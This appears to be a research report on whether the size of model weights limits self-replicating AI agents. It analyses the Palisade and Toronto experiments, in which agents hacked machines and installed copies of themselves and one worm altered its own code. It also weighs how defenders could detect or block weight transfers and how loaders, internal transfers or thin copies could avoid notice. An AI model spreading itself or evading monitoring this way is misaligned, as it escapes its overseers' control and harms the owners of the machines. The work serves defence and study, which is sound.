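A long transfer is more likely to meet an interruption. If interruptions come at random, at an average rate of *r* per day, the chance that a transfer lasting *t* days avoids them all is

chance of no interruption = e^(−*rt*)

The Commerce Commission found that the median household on Starlink, a satellite service, had 0.6 disconnections a day lasting 30 seconds or longer. Average upload speed on Starlink's fastest measured plan was 51 Mbit/s. At that speed, uploading 13.5 GB takes 35 minutes, with a 1.5 per cent chance of a disconnection. The 119 GB model takes about five hours, with a 12 per cent chance, and a 1,050 GB model takes 46 hours, with a 68 per cent chance. Disconnections are much rarer on fibre.

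How much a disconnection costs depends on the copying software. Some programs wait out a short gap or later continue from the point they had reached, so they lose little more than the length of the outage. TelecomLead's *NBN Broadband Services Support Australian Small and Medium-Sized Businesses* reports that 57 per cent of outages on the connections tested lasted less than three minutes. Other programs have to start again from the beginning. In that case the average time to finish, leaving out the outages themselves, is

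average time with restarts = (e^(*rt*) − 1) / *r*

On the satellite line, restarts add about 20 minutes to the transfer of the 119 GB model but increase the transfer time of the 1,050 GB model from 46 hours to 86. The added time therefore grows much faster than model size.

A long transfer can fail even if the connection holds. An office computer that its owner switches off every evening cannot complete a 13-hour transfer in one working day. Software may also abort a copy that takes too long, and timeouts during transfer were among the common causes of failure in Air and colleagues' experiments.

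### Inside one network

Machines in the same office or data centre can exchange files without using the internet connection. Wired office networks commonly run at 1 Gbit/s in both directions, so the 119 GB model can move between two machines in about 16 minutes, even if the office's internet line is ten times slower.

The difference grows with the number of machines, because only the first copy has to come over the internet. Downloading the model separately to ten computers through a 100 Mbit/s internet line takes more than 26 hours. Downloading it once takes 2 hours 39 minutes, and that computer can then copy it to the other nine over the office network in another 2 hours 23 minutes.

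In most of Air and colleagues' runs, the attacking and target machines were two containers (isolated environments that behave like separate computers) on the same server. The weights therefore did not cross an office network or the internet, and the server's disks and software determined how fast they transferred. Only the chain across three continents tested a transfer between distant machines.

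## What the replication experiments measured

In two experiments in 2026, AI agents broke into machines and set up working copies of themselves there without human help. Air and colleagues ran one at Palisade Research, a security research lab. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, ran the other. Both groups published success rates for individual steps, so readers can see how often runs failed while moving the weights. Both also reported how long the spread took, but not how long the transfer alone took. Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment independently.

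### Other tests of replication

Earlier tests either gave the agent access to the new machine from the start or tested the necessary skills one at a time. According to Air and colleagues, Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, copied itself in 70 per cent of runs when it had direct access to the new machine. That result covers copying and setting up the model but not breaking into the machine.

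*RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from 2025, covers four areas: obtaining resources such as computing power, getting model weights out of where they are stored, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. Five leading models of the time passed many of the tasks but did not pose a credible threat of replicating. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but a model that can do each of them might still fail to combine them.

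*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as self-replicating only if it copies its weights, code and supporting software to other machines. In its tests, agents look after a running AI service, so they have legitimate access to the machines and do not need to break in. One scenario adds an automated process that keeps shutting down parts of the service.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a way to replicate without copying weights. The parent model writes the training material and the code that defines and trains its offspring, and the offspring learns its weights from scratch. Most of the experiments use models with 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the largest of these would take up 2.4 MB, which would be easy to copy anyway. For a model large enough to break into other machines, this method would replace a long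 transfer with a training run that needs far more computing power than an agent is likely to find on one machine.

### Palisade's success rates

A standard run at Palisade used two containers on one server with graphics processors. One container held the agent and the weights, and the other ran a web application with a single planted weakness. Air and colleagues told the agent which machine to attack but not what the weakness was. The agent had to get in, gain full control of the machine, copy over the weights and the harness, and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy of the model answered requests. Air and colleagues tested separately whether the copy could attack another machine.

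The four Qwen models copied their own weights, while the six closed models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, installed the 119 GB weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The table shows how many runs reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused the task. Hops 2 and 3 started from replicas that earlier runs had produced, and each hop had a different target.

| Model doing the copying | Runs | Found the weights | Got them onto the target | Working replica |
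|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, hop 1 | 47 | 12 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, hop 2 | 114 | 49 | 22 | 10 (9%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, hop 3 | 94 | 24 | 16 | 6 (6%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 7 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 27 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 35 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
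| GPT-5 | 47 | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 78 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 (33%) |

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs at the first hop, and GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82. If refusals count as failures, their success rates fall to 7 and 15 per cent. For an open-weight model, the success rate excluding refusals better indicates the danger, because anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse.

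The percentages are rough because each is based on a few dozen runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 22 to 47 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B and 65 to 90 per cent for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was clearly better than the rest. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both scored 33 per cent, but GPT-5.4 had to install a 119 GB file, while Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights, which take up at most 54 GB.

### How often copying the weights failed

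Opus 4, released in May 2025, got the weights onto the target in only 23 per cent of the runs in which it had found them. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in every run in which it had found them. Both models had to install the same 119 GB, so the size of the file cannot explain the difference. The success rate for OpenAI's models fell from 48 per cent for GPT-5 to 28 per cent for GPT-5.1, then rose to 85 per cent for GPT-5.4.

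Opus 4.6's record may be partly because it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, instead of copying them from the attacking machine, more often than any other model did.

Among the runs that reached the copying stage, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B transferred the weights in 9 of 12 at the first hop, 22 of 49 at the second and 16 of 24 at the third. The combined rate was 47 of 85, or 55 per cent, and chance could account for the differences between hops. Most of this model's runs never reached that stage.

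| Where the run ended | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before gaining full control | 17 | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| Starting the second agent | 15 | 50 | 61 | 126 |
| Finding the weights | 3 | 8 | 5 | 16 |
| Copying the weights | 3 | 27 | 8 | 38 |
| Starting the model | 0 | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Working replica | 9 | 10 | 6 | 25 |

In the Qwen runs, the agent that broke in had to start a second agent to do the copying. More than half of the 230 failures happened at this handoff, often because the second agent never started. Air and colleagues divided the work because a single agent would have filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at a time. Copying the weights accounted for 38 failures, about one in six.

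The share of runs that produced a replica fell from 19 per cent at the first hop to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third because the agent copied itself less often after gaining full control. It gained full control in 64 per cent of runs at the first hop and in about 95 per cent at the other two. Once in control, it produced a replica in 30 per cent of cases at the first hop, 9 per cent at the second and 7 per cent at the third. One possible reason is that the later hops started from machines that an agent had set up, which may have been harder to copy than the researchers' own installation.

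The better models had more runs fail while starting the copied model than while copying it. Opus 4.5 failed in 5 runs during copying and 26 afterwards, GPT-5.4 in 5 and 17, and Qwen3.6-27B in none and 11. The inference server has to match the machine's processors and software libraries and load the weights without running out of memory. A smaller model would ease the memory problem but would need most of the same installation work.

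Air and colleagues attribute the failures after the handoff mainly to full context windows and transfers that timed out, rather than to a lack of ability. They do not say how many runs failed for each reason. Only timeouts depend directly on file size, since copying 119 GB can exceed a time limit that a small program would never reach. Ability probably matters too, given how differently Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 performed with the same file.

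These copying rates are weak evidence of how often copying would succeed over real connections, because the weights stayed on the server unless the agent chose to download them. If some transfers timed out within a single server, more would time out over a slow connection unless the time limit were longer.

### The chain of four machines

In the one test that used real networks, Air and colleagues rented four servers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Each had one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine and did not intervene again. The agent took over the other three in turn, with a new replica making each attack. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes each. Air and colleagues give a range of 30 to 60 minutes for replications in general.

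They do not report how much of that time was spent moving the weights, but it can be estimated from the file size, which is 54 GB at 16 bits per weight.

| Speed of the transfer | Time for 54 GB | Share of a 54-minute hop |
|---|---|---|
| 213 Mbit/s (one TCP connection with a 4 MB window and a 150 ms round trip) | 34 min | 63% |
| 590 Mbit/s (average in the INTELLECT-2 network) | 12 min | 23% |
| 1 Gbit/s | 7 min | 13% |
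| 10 Gbit/s | 43 s | 1% |

The transfer may therefore have taken a small part of each hop or more than half of it. It cannot have been much slower than in the first row, because at 134 Mbit/s copying the weights would have taken the whole 54 minutes. On a 100 Mbit/s line it would have taken 72 minutes, so an agent on an ordinary office connection could not have matched this pace.

The chain was demonstrated once, and most attempts at one would fail early. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 33 per cent of the time in the containers, and at that rate three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries. Multiplying Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rates at the three hops gives roughly one in 900. An agent that could retry after a failure would do much better. In separate container runs, the copying agent also had to launch the next attack itself. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working replica in 2 of 32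 of these runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 1 of 16.

Palisade also published a simulator that extends its measurements to a growing population of replicas. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that with Opus and an unlimited supply of targets, the simulator projects 13,000 replicas in 12 hours, which Palisade calls an upper limit. A simple calculation gives almost the same number. If every replica makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81 per cent of the time, as Opus 4.6 did, then after 12 hours, or 16 rounds, there are 1.81^16 replicas, or about 13,000.

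This assumes that each new replica is as capable as Opus 4.6. But in the experiments, Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which succeeded in 19 per cent of its own runs at the first hop. At that rate, the same 16 rounds produce about 16 replicas. For the number of replicas to grow at the faster rate, Opus would have to copy its own weights, which it could not access and which may be many times larger than Qwen's.

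### The Toronto worm

Palisade tested one agent against one named machine at a time. Guan and colleagues released a worm into a simulated company network and let it choose its own targets. The network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations, and small devices such as cameras and a printer. Each machine had at least one planted weakness. The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. They ran the experiment 15 times, each time starting the worm on a single machine and leaving it alone for seven days.

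On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and set up replicas on 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest line of descent in a run averaged five generations. Because the worm could change its own code, and sometimes did, Guan and colleagues checked the machines directly instead of relying on its logs.

The worm gained full control in 44 per cent of its attempts and then set up a replica in 88 per cent of those cases, using ready-made copying tools in the harness. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, multiplies the rates for the separate stages to get a success rate of about 37 per cent for a complete attack. The worm still reached most of the network because other replicas could attack a machine again after one had failed.

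The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Guan and colleagues attribute this pace to the model, since each target required hundreds of requests to it to examine the machine, plan an attack, write the code and work out what had gone wrong. Their explanation fits a run that they left out of the averages. They had accidentally packed a file of administrator passwords with the worm, which found the passwords and shared them among its replicas. It no longer had to work out an attack for each machine, and it spread much faster.

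The worm spent none of the five days moving weights, because Guan and colleagues kept the models in a shared pool outside the test network. They did this because they had only 30 graphics processors for 15 simultaneous runs. Five of the 33 machines represented machines with graphics processors. When the worm took over one of them, it started more replicas there, but these sent their requests to the pool like all the others. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a worm with only one machine able to run the model might have spread more slowly.

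Copying the model would probably not have added much time. A model that fits on an 80 GB processor has a file of at most 80 GB, which takes 11 minutes to transfer over a 1 Gbit/s office network. Copying it to all five machines in turn would take less than an hour, or about nine hours at 100 Mbit/s, which is 7 per cent of the five days.

The shared pool may also help explain why the number of infected machines at first grew linearly instead of exponentially. Each run could make about ten requests to the pool at a time, no matter how many replicas it had, so every new replica left less capacity for the others. A worm that set up its own model on each suitable machine would gain capacity as it spread, and its growth might speed up.

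The Toronto worm averaged about 33 hours per generation, with five generations in seven days, compared with 54 minutes per hop in Palisade's chain. Palisade's agent knew which machine to attack next and faced one simple weakness on it. The Toronto worm had to explore a network and often spent a long time on one machine before giving up. A seven-minute transfer would take up 13 per cent of Palisade's average hop but less than 0.5 per cent of a Toronto generation.

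### Setting up the model on a captured machine

Guan and colleagues tested the missing step separately, with real graphics processors attached to the five machines. They gave the agent administrator access, so the test measured only its ability to set up a replica, not to break in. The agent installed and started a local model and a replica that used it in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 per cent). On the same machines, it set up ordinary replicas, which can send their requests to a model elsewhere, in 30 of 32 attempts (93.8 per cent).

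In this test, a full copy failed in about 31 per cent of attempts and a thin copy in about 6 per cent. Guan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the work of installing and configuring the inference server and connecting replicas to it. They expect better tools to remove much of this work. They do not report how large the file was or how long it took to transfer.

Palisade's results for Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B are consistent with this explanation. In the runs where these models had gained full control of the target, most failures came after the weights had arrived. In both experiments, a full copy was harder to make than a thin one largely because the model needs special hardware and a complicated installation, and a faster connection would not help with either.

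A failed installation also mattered less in Toronto than at Palisade. If the Toronto agent could not get a local model running, it could still start a replica that used the pool. Palisade's agents had no such alternative, so a run with a failed installation counted as a failure.

### Easy targets and scarce processors

Both experiments made breaking in easier than it usually is. Palisade's targets had no intrusion detection, limits on repeated requests or other layers of defence. Each web application also held login details for the machine it ran on, which Air and colleagues say is rare in practice. In Toronto, every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other, and the network had no software to detect or stop the worm. Guan and colleagues call this open layout a worst case. A real company network would contain many machines without an obvious weakness, and the worm would spend time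 on those too.

Against harder targets, agents would succeed less often and take longer to find a way in. The weights would stay the same size, so transferring them would take up a smaller share of each hop. Palisade's short hops therefore probably overstate the share of an agent's time spent moving weights, at least over connections as fast as those between the rented servers.

Newer models would probably raise the success rates again. Both groups used models released no later than spring 2026, and the results for Claude show how much they can rise in nine months. Neither group trained a model for the task, and Air and colleagues did not tune their harnesses for it either.

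The researchers also supplied the hardware. Every Palisade target had enough graphics processors, memory and disk space for the model. In the Toronto experiment, 5 of the 33 machines (15 per cent) counted as having a suitable processor, probably a much higher share than in an ordinary office. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find such machines itself. Air and colleagues expect the small fraction of internet servers with suitable processors to grow as companies install more of these processors and capable models get smaller.

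Guan and colleagues describe suitable processors as widely deployed. They estimate from NVIDIA's revenue and reported prices that the company shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors over four years, most of them with at least 80 GB of memory. The estimate may be too high, because dividing the $472 billion of revenue by prices of $25,000 to $40,000 gives 12 to 19 million, and some of that revenue came from network equipment.

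Both descriptions can be true, because millions of processors can still be in a small fraction of the world's servers. Data-centre servers often hold eight processors each, so 15 million would fill about two million machines. Many of these belong to large cloud companies and AI developers, and an agent on the internet may be unable to reach them. Neither group counted how many suitable machines are both reachable and poorly defended, and Palisade's simulator has an unlimited supply of them.

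## Whether the transfer would be noticed

In May 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, argued that the size of the weights would make a self-copying agent easy to notice. He told the Guardian that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every newly hacked machine would be like walking through a china shop "swinging around a ball and chain", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought the results of Air and colleagues' experiments would look far less frightening on a real company network with even a medium level of monitoring. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also expected that sending hundreds of gigabytes over a monitored network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic.

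These amounts are on the high side. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself more reliably than the 119 GB model, takes up at most 54 GB. O'Reilly's comparison also assumes a full copy on every hacked machine, though most could not run one. Copying an 80 GB model to the five suitable machines in the Toronto test network would take 400 GB, compared with 2.6 TB for all 33. Still, 400 GB is a lot of traffic for an office of that size.

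Air and colleagues agree that a defender could in principle detect such an agent from large file transfers, unusual use of graphics processors, new vLLM processes and network scanning. But they expect detection to be difficult in practice, partly because large model transfers and inference servers are routine wherever people work with AI. Their agents also moved the weights with several tools and set up each replica differently.

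Every method in the experiments moved about 119 GB, so a count of bytes is about the same whichever tool is used. A rule that looks for one copying program will miss the others. Differences in setup affect searches on the machine itself but not measurements of its traffic. The overlap with legitimate work is a more serious problem, and how serious depends on what is normal for the machine.

### What defenders record

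The basic tool for noticing a transfer is the flow record, a short summary of an exchange between two machines. It contains their addresses, the start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes that each sent. Routers, firewalls and cloud networks can produce flow records. The record leaves out the content of the exchange, but it still shows roughly how much data was sent, even if the transfer was encrypted.

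Busy routers often examine only a sample of packets, for example one in 1,000. At that rate, a router would sample about 82,000 of the roughly 82 million packets needed to send 119 GB, enough to estimate the total to within one per cent. A thin copy's 50 KB, however, fits into about 35 packets, and the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 3 per cent.

A volume alert compares these counts with a machine's normal traffic and notifies someone when the difference is large. It can compare the total bytes sent, the bytes sent to one destination, or both. Security teams use these alerts mainly to catch data theft. This work is usually called egress monitoring (recording and checking the data that leaves a machine or network).

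Data-loss prevention software checks the content of outgoing files and messages rather than their volume. It looks for material that a company wants to keep private, such as card numbers or documents marked confidential. The weights of an open-weight model are public, so the software would not flag them unless somebody added a rule for model files. The software is more useful to an AI developer whose own weights are secret.

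Cloud customers might also notice the transfer on their bills. Large providers charge for data that leaves their networks, often around nine cents a gigabyte, so sending 119 GB would cost about $11. Air and colleagues put the rent for the two processors that run the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model at $5 to $8 an hour. The transfer would therefore cost about as much as two hours of computing, which few people would notice on a monthly bill. Providers usually charge nothing for incoming data, so the transfer would not appear on the receiving customer's bill. The provider's traffic logs, a form of flow record, are much more useful for detecting the transfer, but customers often have to switch them on and pay to store them.

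### The same 119 GB in two places

Suppose an office file server normally sends 2 GB a day, and one afternoon it sends 119 GB, about two months of its usual traffic, to a machine it has rarely connected to. An alert set at 10 GB, five times the normal daily traffic, would detect this. It would also detect a transfer of the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which takes up 13.5 GB.

If a server sends a full backup of several hundred gigabytes once a month, an alert based on volume alone will produce a false alarm every month, and staff may learn to ignore it. Also checking the destination prevents most of these false alarms, because backups go to the same few machines each time.

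Now suppose the 119 GB comes from a machine in an AI cluster, a group of connected computers on which a company trains or runs models. The machine normally sends 2 TB a day, mostly model files and saved states of models in training. The extra 119 GB is 6 per cent of that and could easily fall within the normal variation from day to day. The 10 GB alert would be useless because normal traffic would trigger it about seven minutes after midnight every day. Such volumes are realistic, given that the INTELLECT-2 cluster sent out 62 GB after every round of training.

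Defenders in an AI cluster therefore have to look at where the weights go. In a cluster with 200 large model transfers a day and one malicious transfer a year, checking every transfer would mean going through 73,000 legitimate ones to find it. If 99 per cent of the legitimate transfers run along known routes, such as from the company's model store to the machines that serve customers, a rule that ignores those routes leaves two a day, which one person could check. The rule would miss a malicious transfer that followed a known route. Network scanning, another of the signs that Air and colleagues list, is unusual even in an AI cluster, so a large transfer from a machine that has just scanned its neighbours is worth checking wherever it goes.

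O'Reilly's objection is therefore strongest for machines that could seldom run a full copy anyway. Few office file servers have the graphics processors for a 122-billion-parameter model, and many of the machines that do have them are in clusters where such transfers are routine. Office workstations with a powerful graphics card, bought for design or engineering work, are an intermediate case. They could run a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, and a 13.5 GB transfer between two of them would normally be unusual enough to detect, if anyone records the traffic between them.

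### Traffic inside the network

Companies often do not record traffic between machines on their own networks. Data on its way to the internet usually passes through a few firewalls or routers, where a company can measure all of it. But two machines in the same office can exchange files through a local switch, so the data never reaches the firewall. Recording this internal traffic requires equipment or software at many more points and produces far more data to store and examine.

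A full copy can do most of its copying inside one network. If one office computer downloads the 119 GB model and passes it on to nine others, a firewall at the edge of the network records one incoming transfer. The nine internal transfers, 1,071 GB in all, appear only in internal records. Downloads are also less suspicious than uploads, because most offices download much more than they upload. If the model came from a machine in another company, that company would be more likely to notice the transfer, because the upload would be unusual.

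Dividing a network into separate parts (segmentation) helps a company notice the transfer, because traffic between the parts has to pass through a checkpoint where the company can record or block it. A worm would have to send its weights past a checkpoint each time it moved to a new part. The Toronto network had no such divisions.

O'Reilly's objection concerns company networks and does not cover home networks, which usually have no monitoring at all. Zhou and Freeman studied household devices because these typically have poor security, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Much smaller models may be enough for such devices. In their tests, a 9-billion-parameter model got an inference server running on eight of nine types of hardware. At 4 bits, a model of that size takes up about 4.5 GB.

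A television box downloads that much in two hours of high-definition video at 5 Mbit/s. When 15 boxes share a 25-billion-parameter model, each receives on average about 0.8 GB, the equivalent of 22 minutes of video. The volume of incoming data would therefore reveal almost nothing. Uploads are easier to notice, because a television box normally sends very little. The internet provider is best placed to see them, since it measures every customer's traffic, and it could recognise the same change in many homes at once more easily than a change in one. But providers have little reason to question a few extra gigabytes from a single household.

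### Recording, alerting and stopping

A network can record a transfer without anyone checking the record, and an alert can arrive after the transfer is over. The table shows how much time the 10 GB alert leaves to stop the transfer of the 119 GB model, assuming the system counts bytes without delay.

| Speed | Whole transfer | Alert after | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Mbit/s | 13 h 13 min | 1 h 7 min | 12 h 7 min |
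| 100 Mbit/s | 2 h 39 min | 13 min | 2 h 25 min |
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 min | 80 s | 14 min 30 s |
| 10 Gbit/s | 95 s | 8 s | 87 s |

Real systems have delays. A router usually reports on a long exchange at intervals of one minute to half an hour, depending on its settings. With a five-minute interval, the first report on a 1 Gbit/s transfer arrives after 37.5 GB have been sent, when less than 11 minutes of the transfer remain. With a half-hour interval, the transfer finishes before the first report. A security team that reads its alerts once an hour could stop the transfer on a 100 Mbit/s office line, but on a faster network only an automatic block would be quick enough.

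The defender has one advantage over someone trying to stop document theft, because an incomplete set of weights does not work, while each stolen document is a loss as soon as it leaves. A block that takes effect after 110 of the 119 GB have been sent still prevents the full copy. The block has to stay in place, because some copying programs can resume where they stopped, and the agent on the sending machine remains active until someone removes it.

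Defenders also have some time after the transfer finishes, because the agent has to get the model running before the new machine can attack another. A defender who responds within, say, 20 minutes may be too late to stop the transfer but still have time to disconnect the machine that received the weights.

Air and colleagues doubt that people can keep up with replication, which takes 30 to 60 minutes, because companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. That median covers intrusions of every kind, most of which do not involve an unexplained transfer of 119 GB, so it probably overstates the time needed by a company with alerts for large transfers. It could be about right for a company that records traffic but never examines it.

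Once somebody has found one infected machine, even old flow records are useful. They show which machine sent it the weights and which machines it sent them to, so an investigator can follow the large transfers in both directions and list the full copies. If the company has kept records of internal traffic, this may take only hours and avoid a search of every computer. The method does not find thin copies, which involve too little data to stand out.

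Nobody seems to have published a measured detection rate for such transfers. The Palisade and Toronto experiments ran without intrusion detection, so neither tested whether a defender would notice. O'Reilly's prediction and the doubts of Air and colleagues are expert judgements. To test this properly, researchers would release an agent on a company network with ordinary monitoring and report how many transfers triggered an alert, how long each alert took, and how many false alarms staff handled in the same period.

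### Limits on outgoing data

A volume cap stops a machine or network from sending more than a set amount of data.

transfer time in days = size of the weights / daily cap

Under a cap of 10 GB a day, the 119 GB model takes 12 days to transfer, about a thousand times as long as over an unrestricted 1 Gbit/s line. The 13.5 GB model takes a day and a half, and a 1,050 GB model takes 105 days. Unlike an alert, a cap slows the transfer even if nobody is watching, and it gives the defender's other alarms days to go off. The delay shrinks in proportion to the model's size, so a cap is a weaker defence for smaller models.

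The cap has to apply to all the data that leaves the protected network. If it applies to each machine separately, 12 machines with a daily allowance of 10 GB each can together send all 119 GB in one day.

Whether a company can work under a low cap on outgoing data depends on what it does. An office that backs up its files to the cloud may need to send hundreds of gigabytes a day. Machines that only answer requests to a language model need to send much less, because text is small. A token takes up about four bytes, so a billion tokens a day is roughly 4 GB, plus some overhead for addressing and formatting. At 4 GB a day, sending out a terabyte of weights would take 250 days. Moving a new model to another data centre would require an exception to the cap, and the company would have to guard each exception separately.

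Limits on outgoing data are useful to AI developers because their most valuable files are also among their largest. In its 2025 report on the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic described "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. It said it expected to lower these limits until an attacker could hardly steal the weights before being detected. Its February 2026 risk report says that staff also watch for jobs that send out unusual amounts of data, and that the limits would make it harder for Claude Opus 4.6 to copy its own weights out and more likely that Anthropic would catch it trying. Anthropic's descriptions of these controls do not include the limit itself, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

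A cap of this kind suits secret weights, which are stored in only a few places and can't be stolen without being copied out of one of them. It does much less to stop an agent that runs on an open-weight model, because the new machine can download the weights from a public repository.

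## Whether a small loader removes the limit

An agent built on an open-weight model could copy itself to another machine by sending only a loader, a small program that then fetches the larger files it needs. Worms have used loaders since 1988, and a loader can be as short as the worms of 2003. An author might therefore try to use one to get around the size of the weights, though the loader would still have to fetch them.

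### Loaders in earlier worms

Eugene Spafford's *The Internet Worm Program* (1988) describes the two parts of the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet on 2 November 1988. The first part was a bootstrap of 99 lines of source code. Once the worm had found a way into a machine, it made that machine compile and run the bootstrap, which connected back to the attacking machine and fetched the second part, the main program. The main program came in two versions, one for each type of computer the worm could infect.

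Blaster, which spread among Windows machines in August 2003, also fetched its body after getting in. It used a flaw in Windows to run commands on the new machine, which made it download a 6,176-byte file from the machine that attacked it. Even on a 56-kilobit-per-second dial-up line, this download took about a second, while the 119 GB Qwen model would take 197 days.

A loader is useful when a flaw lets an attacker run only a few commands or a short piece of code, as many flaws do. The loader uses that limited access to open a connection that can carry a larger program. The agents in Air and colleagues' experiments didn't face this restriction, because they logged in to the target with full control before they copied anything. In both old worms, the whole body still crossed the network to every new machine, but this wasn't a problem because the body was small.

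Morris and Blaster fetched the rest of their code from the attacking machine, so each infected machine could supply the next. Sobig.F, an email worm of August 2003, instead made infected machines contact 20 fixed servers at a set hour to collect a further program. Security companies and internet providers got nearly all of the servers disconnected in time, and the plan failed.

### Three ways to supply the model

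An AI agent can get a model for a new replica in three ways. The parent (the machine the agent is spreading from) can send the weights, a loader can fetch them from a public repository, or the replica can be a thin copy with no weights of its own. The table compares these options for the 119 GB Qwen model and a harness of 50 MB, the upper estimate for OpenClaw's code.

| | Parent sends the weights | Loader fetches the weights | Thin copy |
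|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaving the parent | about 119 GB | at most about 50 MB | at most about 50 MB |
| Data reaching the new machine | about 119 GB, plus several GB of server software | the same | about 50 MB, then the model's replies |
| Disk space | more than 119 GB | the same | about 50 MB |
| Memory for the model | at least 119 GB | the same | none |
| Outside help during set-up | usually a public software library | a model repository and usually a software library | often a public code library |
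| Outside help afterwards | none | none | a running model, at all times |
| What a defender can cut off | the connection to the parent | the connection to the repository, or the file there | the connection to the model, the account that pays for it, or the machine that runs it |

A small loader greatly reduces how much the parent has to upload. Suppose an agent on a 100 Mbit/s line takes control of ten machines elsewhere. Uploading the weights to all ten would mean sending 1,190 GB, which takes more than 26 hours. Sending ten harnesses takes 40 seconds, and the machines can then download the model at the same time over their own connections. This almost eliminates the parent's outgoing traffic, which is often the easiest sign of copying to notice.

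A small loader helps the new machine much less, because that machine still has to receive, store and load 119 GB. The loader also doesn't help install the inference server, the step where most of the better models' failures occurred in Palisade's tests. Only the thin copy avoids downloading, storing and loading the weights.

Fetching is already a realistic option, since some of Palisade's agents did it unprompted. Air and colleagues did not count these runs, so it is unknown whether fetching succeeded more often than copying.

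Air and colleagues call replicas with directly copied weights "fully self-contained", but installing one may still require internet access, because programs such as vLLM are normally downloaded from a public software library. Guan and colleagues met this need in their isolated network by simulating internet access with a local store of software packages. It is therefore harder to make a full copy on a machine with no internet access, even if the parent can reach that machine and send the weights.

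### Blocking the download at the receiving end

The company that owns the new machine can stop a loader from downloading the weights more reliably than the repository can. Few office computers and web servers need to contact a model repository, so a firewall can block those connections without disrupting ordinary work.

If repositories are blocked, the agent could send the weights from the parent instead. Guan and colleagues' harness, for example, could record that a target had no internet access, so that the agent stopped trying methods that needed a download. Sending the weights from the parent requires the large upload that the loader had avoided, so blocking repositories makes an intrusion slower and easier to notice, but it does not by itself prevent a full copy.

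Machines used for AI work are harder to protect in this way because they need models regularly. A company can keep approved models in an internal store and let its AI machines download only from there. This blocks their access to public repositories, but an agent already inside the network might fetch weights from the store at 10 Gbit/s. The store should therefore require a login and record which machine downloads which model.

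An internal store also has to be closed to the outside. Guan and colleagues' store could serve only packages they had put there beforehand, and separate rules blocked every other route from their servers to the internet. A store that fetches missing files on request is more convenient, but it gives every machine that can use it a connection to the internet.

### What a public repository can do

A repository can log downloads, limit how much each user downloads, and remove files. Each measure works better against some uses than others.

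An agent's copying would be hard to detect from download counts alone. Red Hat AI's version of the Qwen model is downloaded about 71,000 times a month, so an agent that fetched it onto 100 machines in a month would raise the total by 0.14 per cent. The repository's logs become useful once an investigator has found one infected machine and knows when it downloaded the model. If the agent used the same account for every download, the repository could immediately list the other machines. Otherwise, it could look for downloads of the same file from the networks of companies that have reported intrusions.

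Rate limits are a poor fit for this problem. A daily download limit per internet address that was low enough to delay an agent would also delay every legitimate user of a large model. A limit that allowed one such model a day would not delay an agent copying itself to machines with their own addresses, because each new machine needs the weights only once. It would have some effect inside an office, where many computers usually share one address.

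Removing a harmful file works best before many people have downloaded it, but the people who run a hosting site often learn of the file only after that. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) describes a repository that posed as OpenAI's and installed a program that stole passwords and other data. Hugging Face removed the repository after a report from HiddenLayer, a security company, but by then it had reached 244,000 users, according to the headline. That figure may count downloads rather than people, and it does not measure how many machines the program infected.

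That repository also contained a loader. The harmful program was stored elsewhere, and a short file fetched it when the user ran the code, so Hugging Face's automatic scan of the repository's contents did not catch it. With an AI agent's loader, the harmful part would instead come from the parent, and the large, harmless-looking part from the repository. Scanning the repository would not help either, because the weights of an ordinary open model are the same file whoever downloads them.

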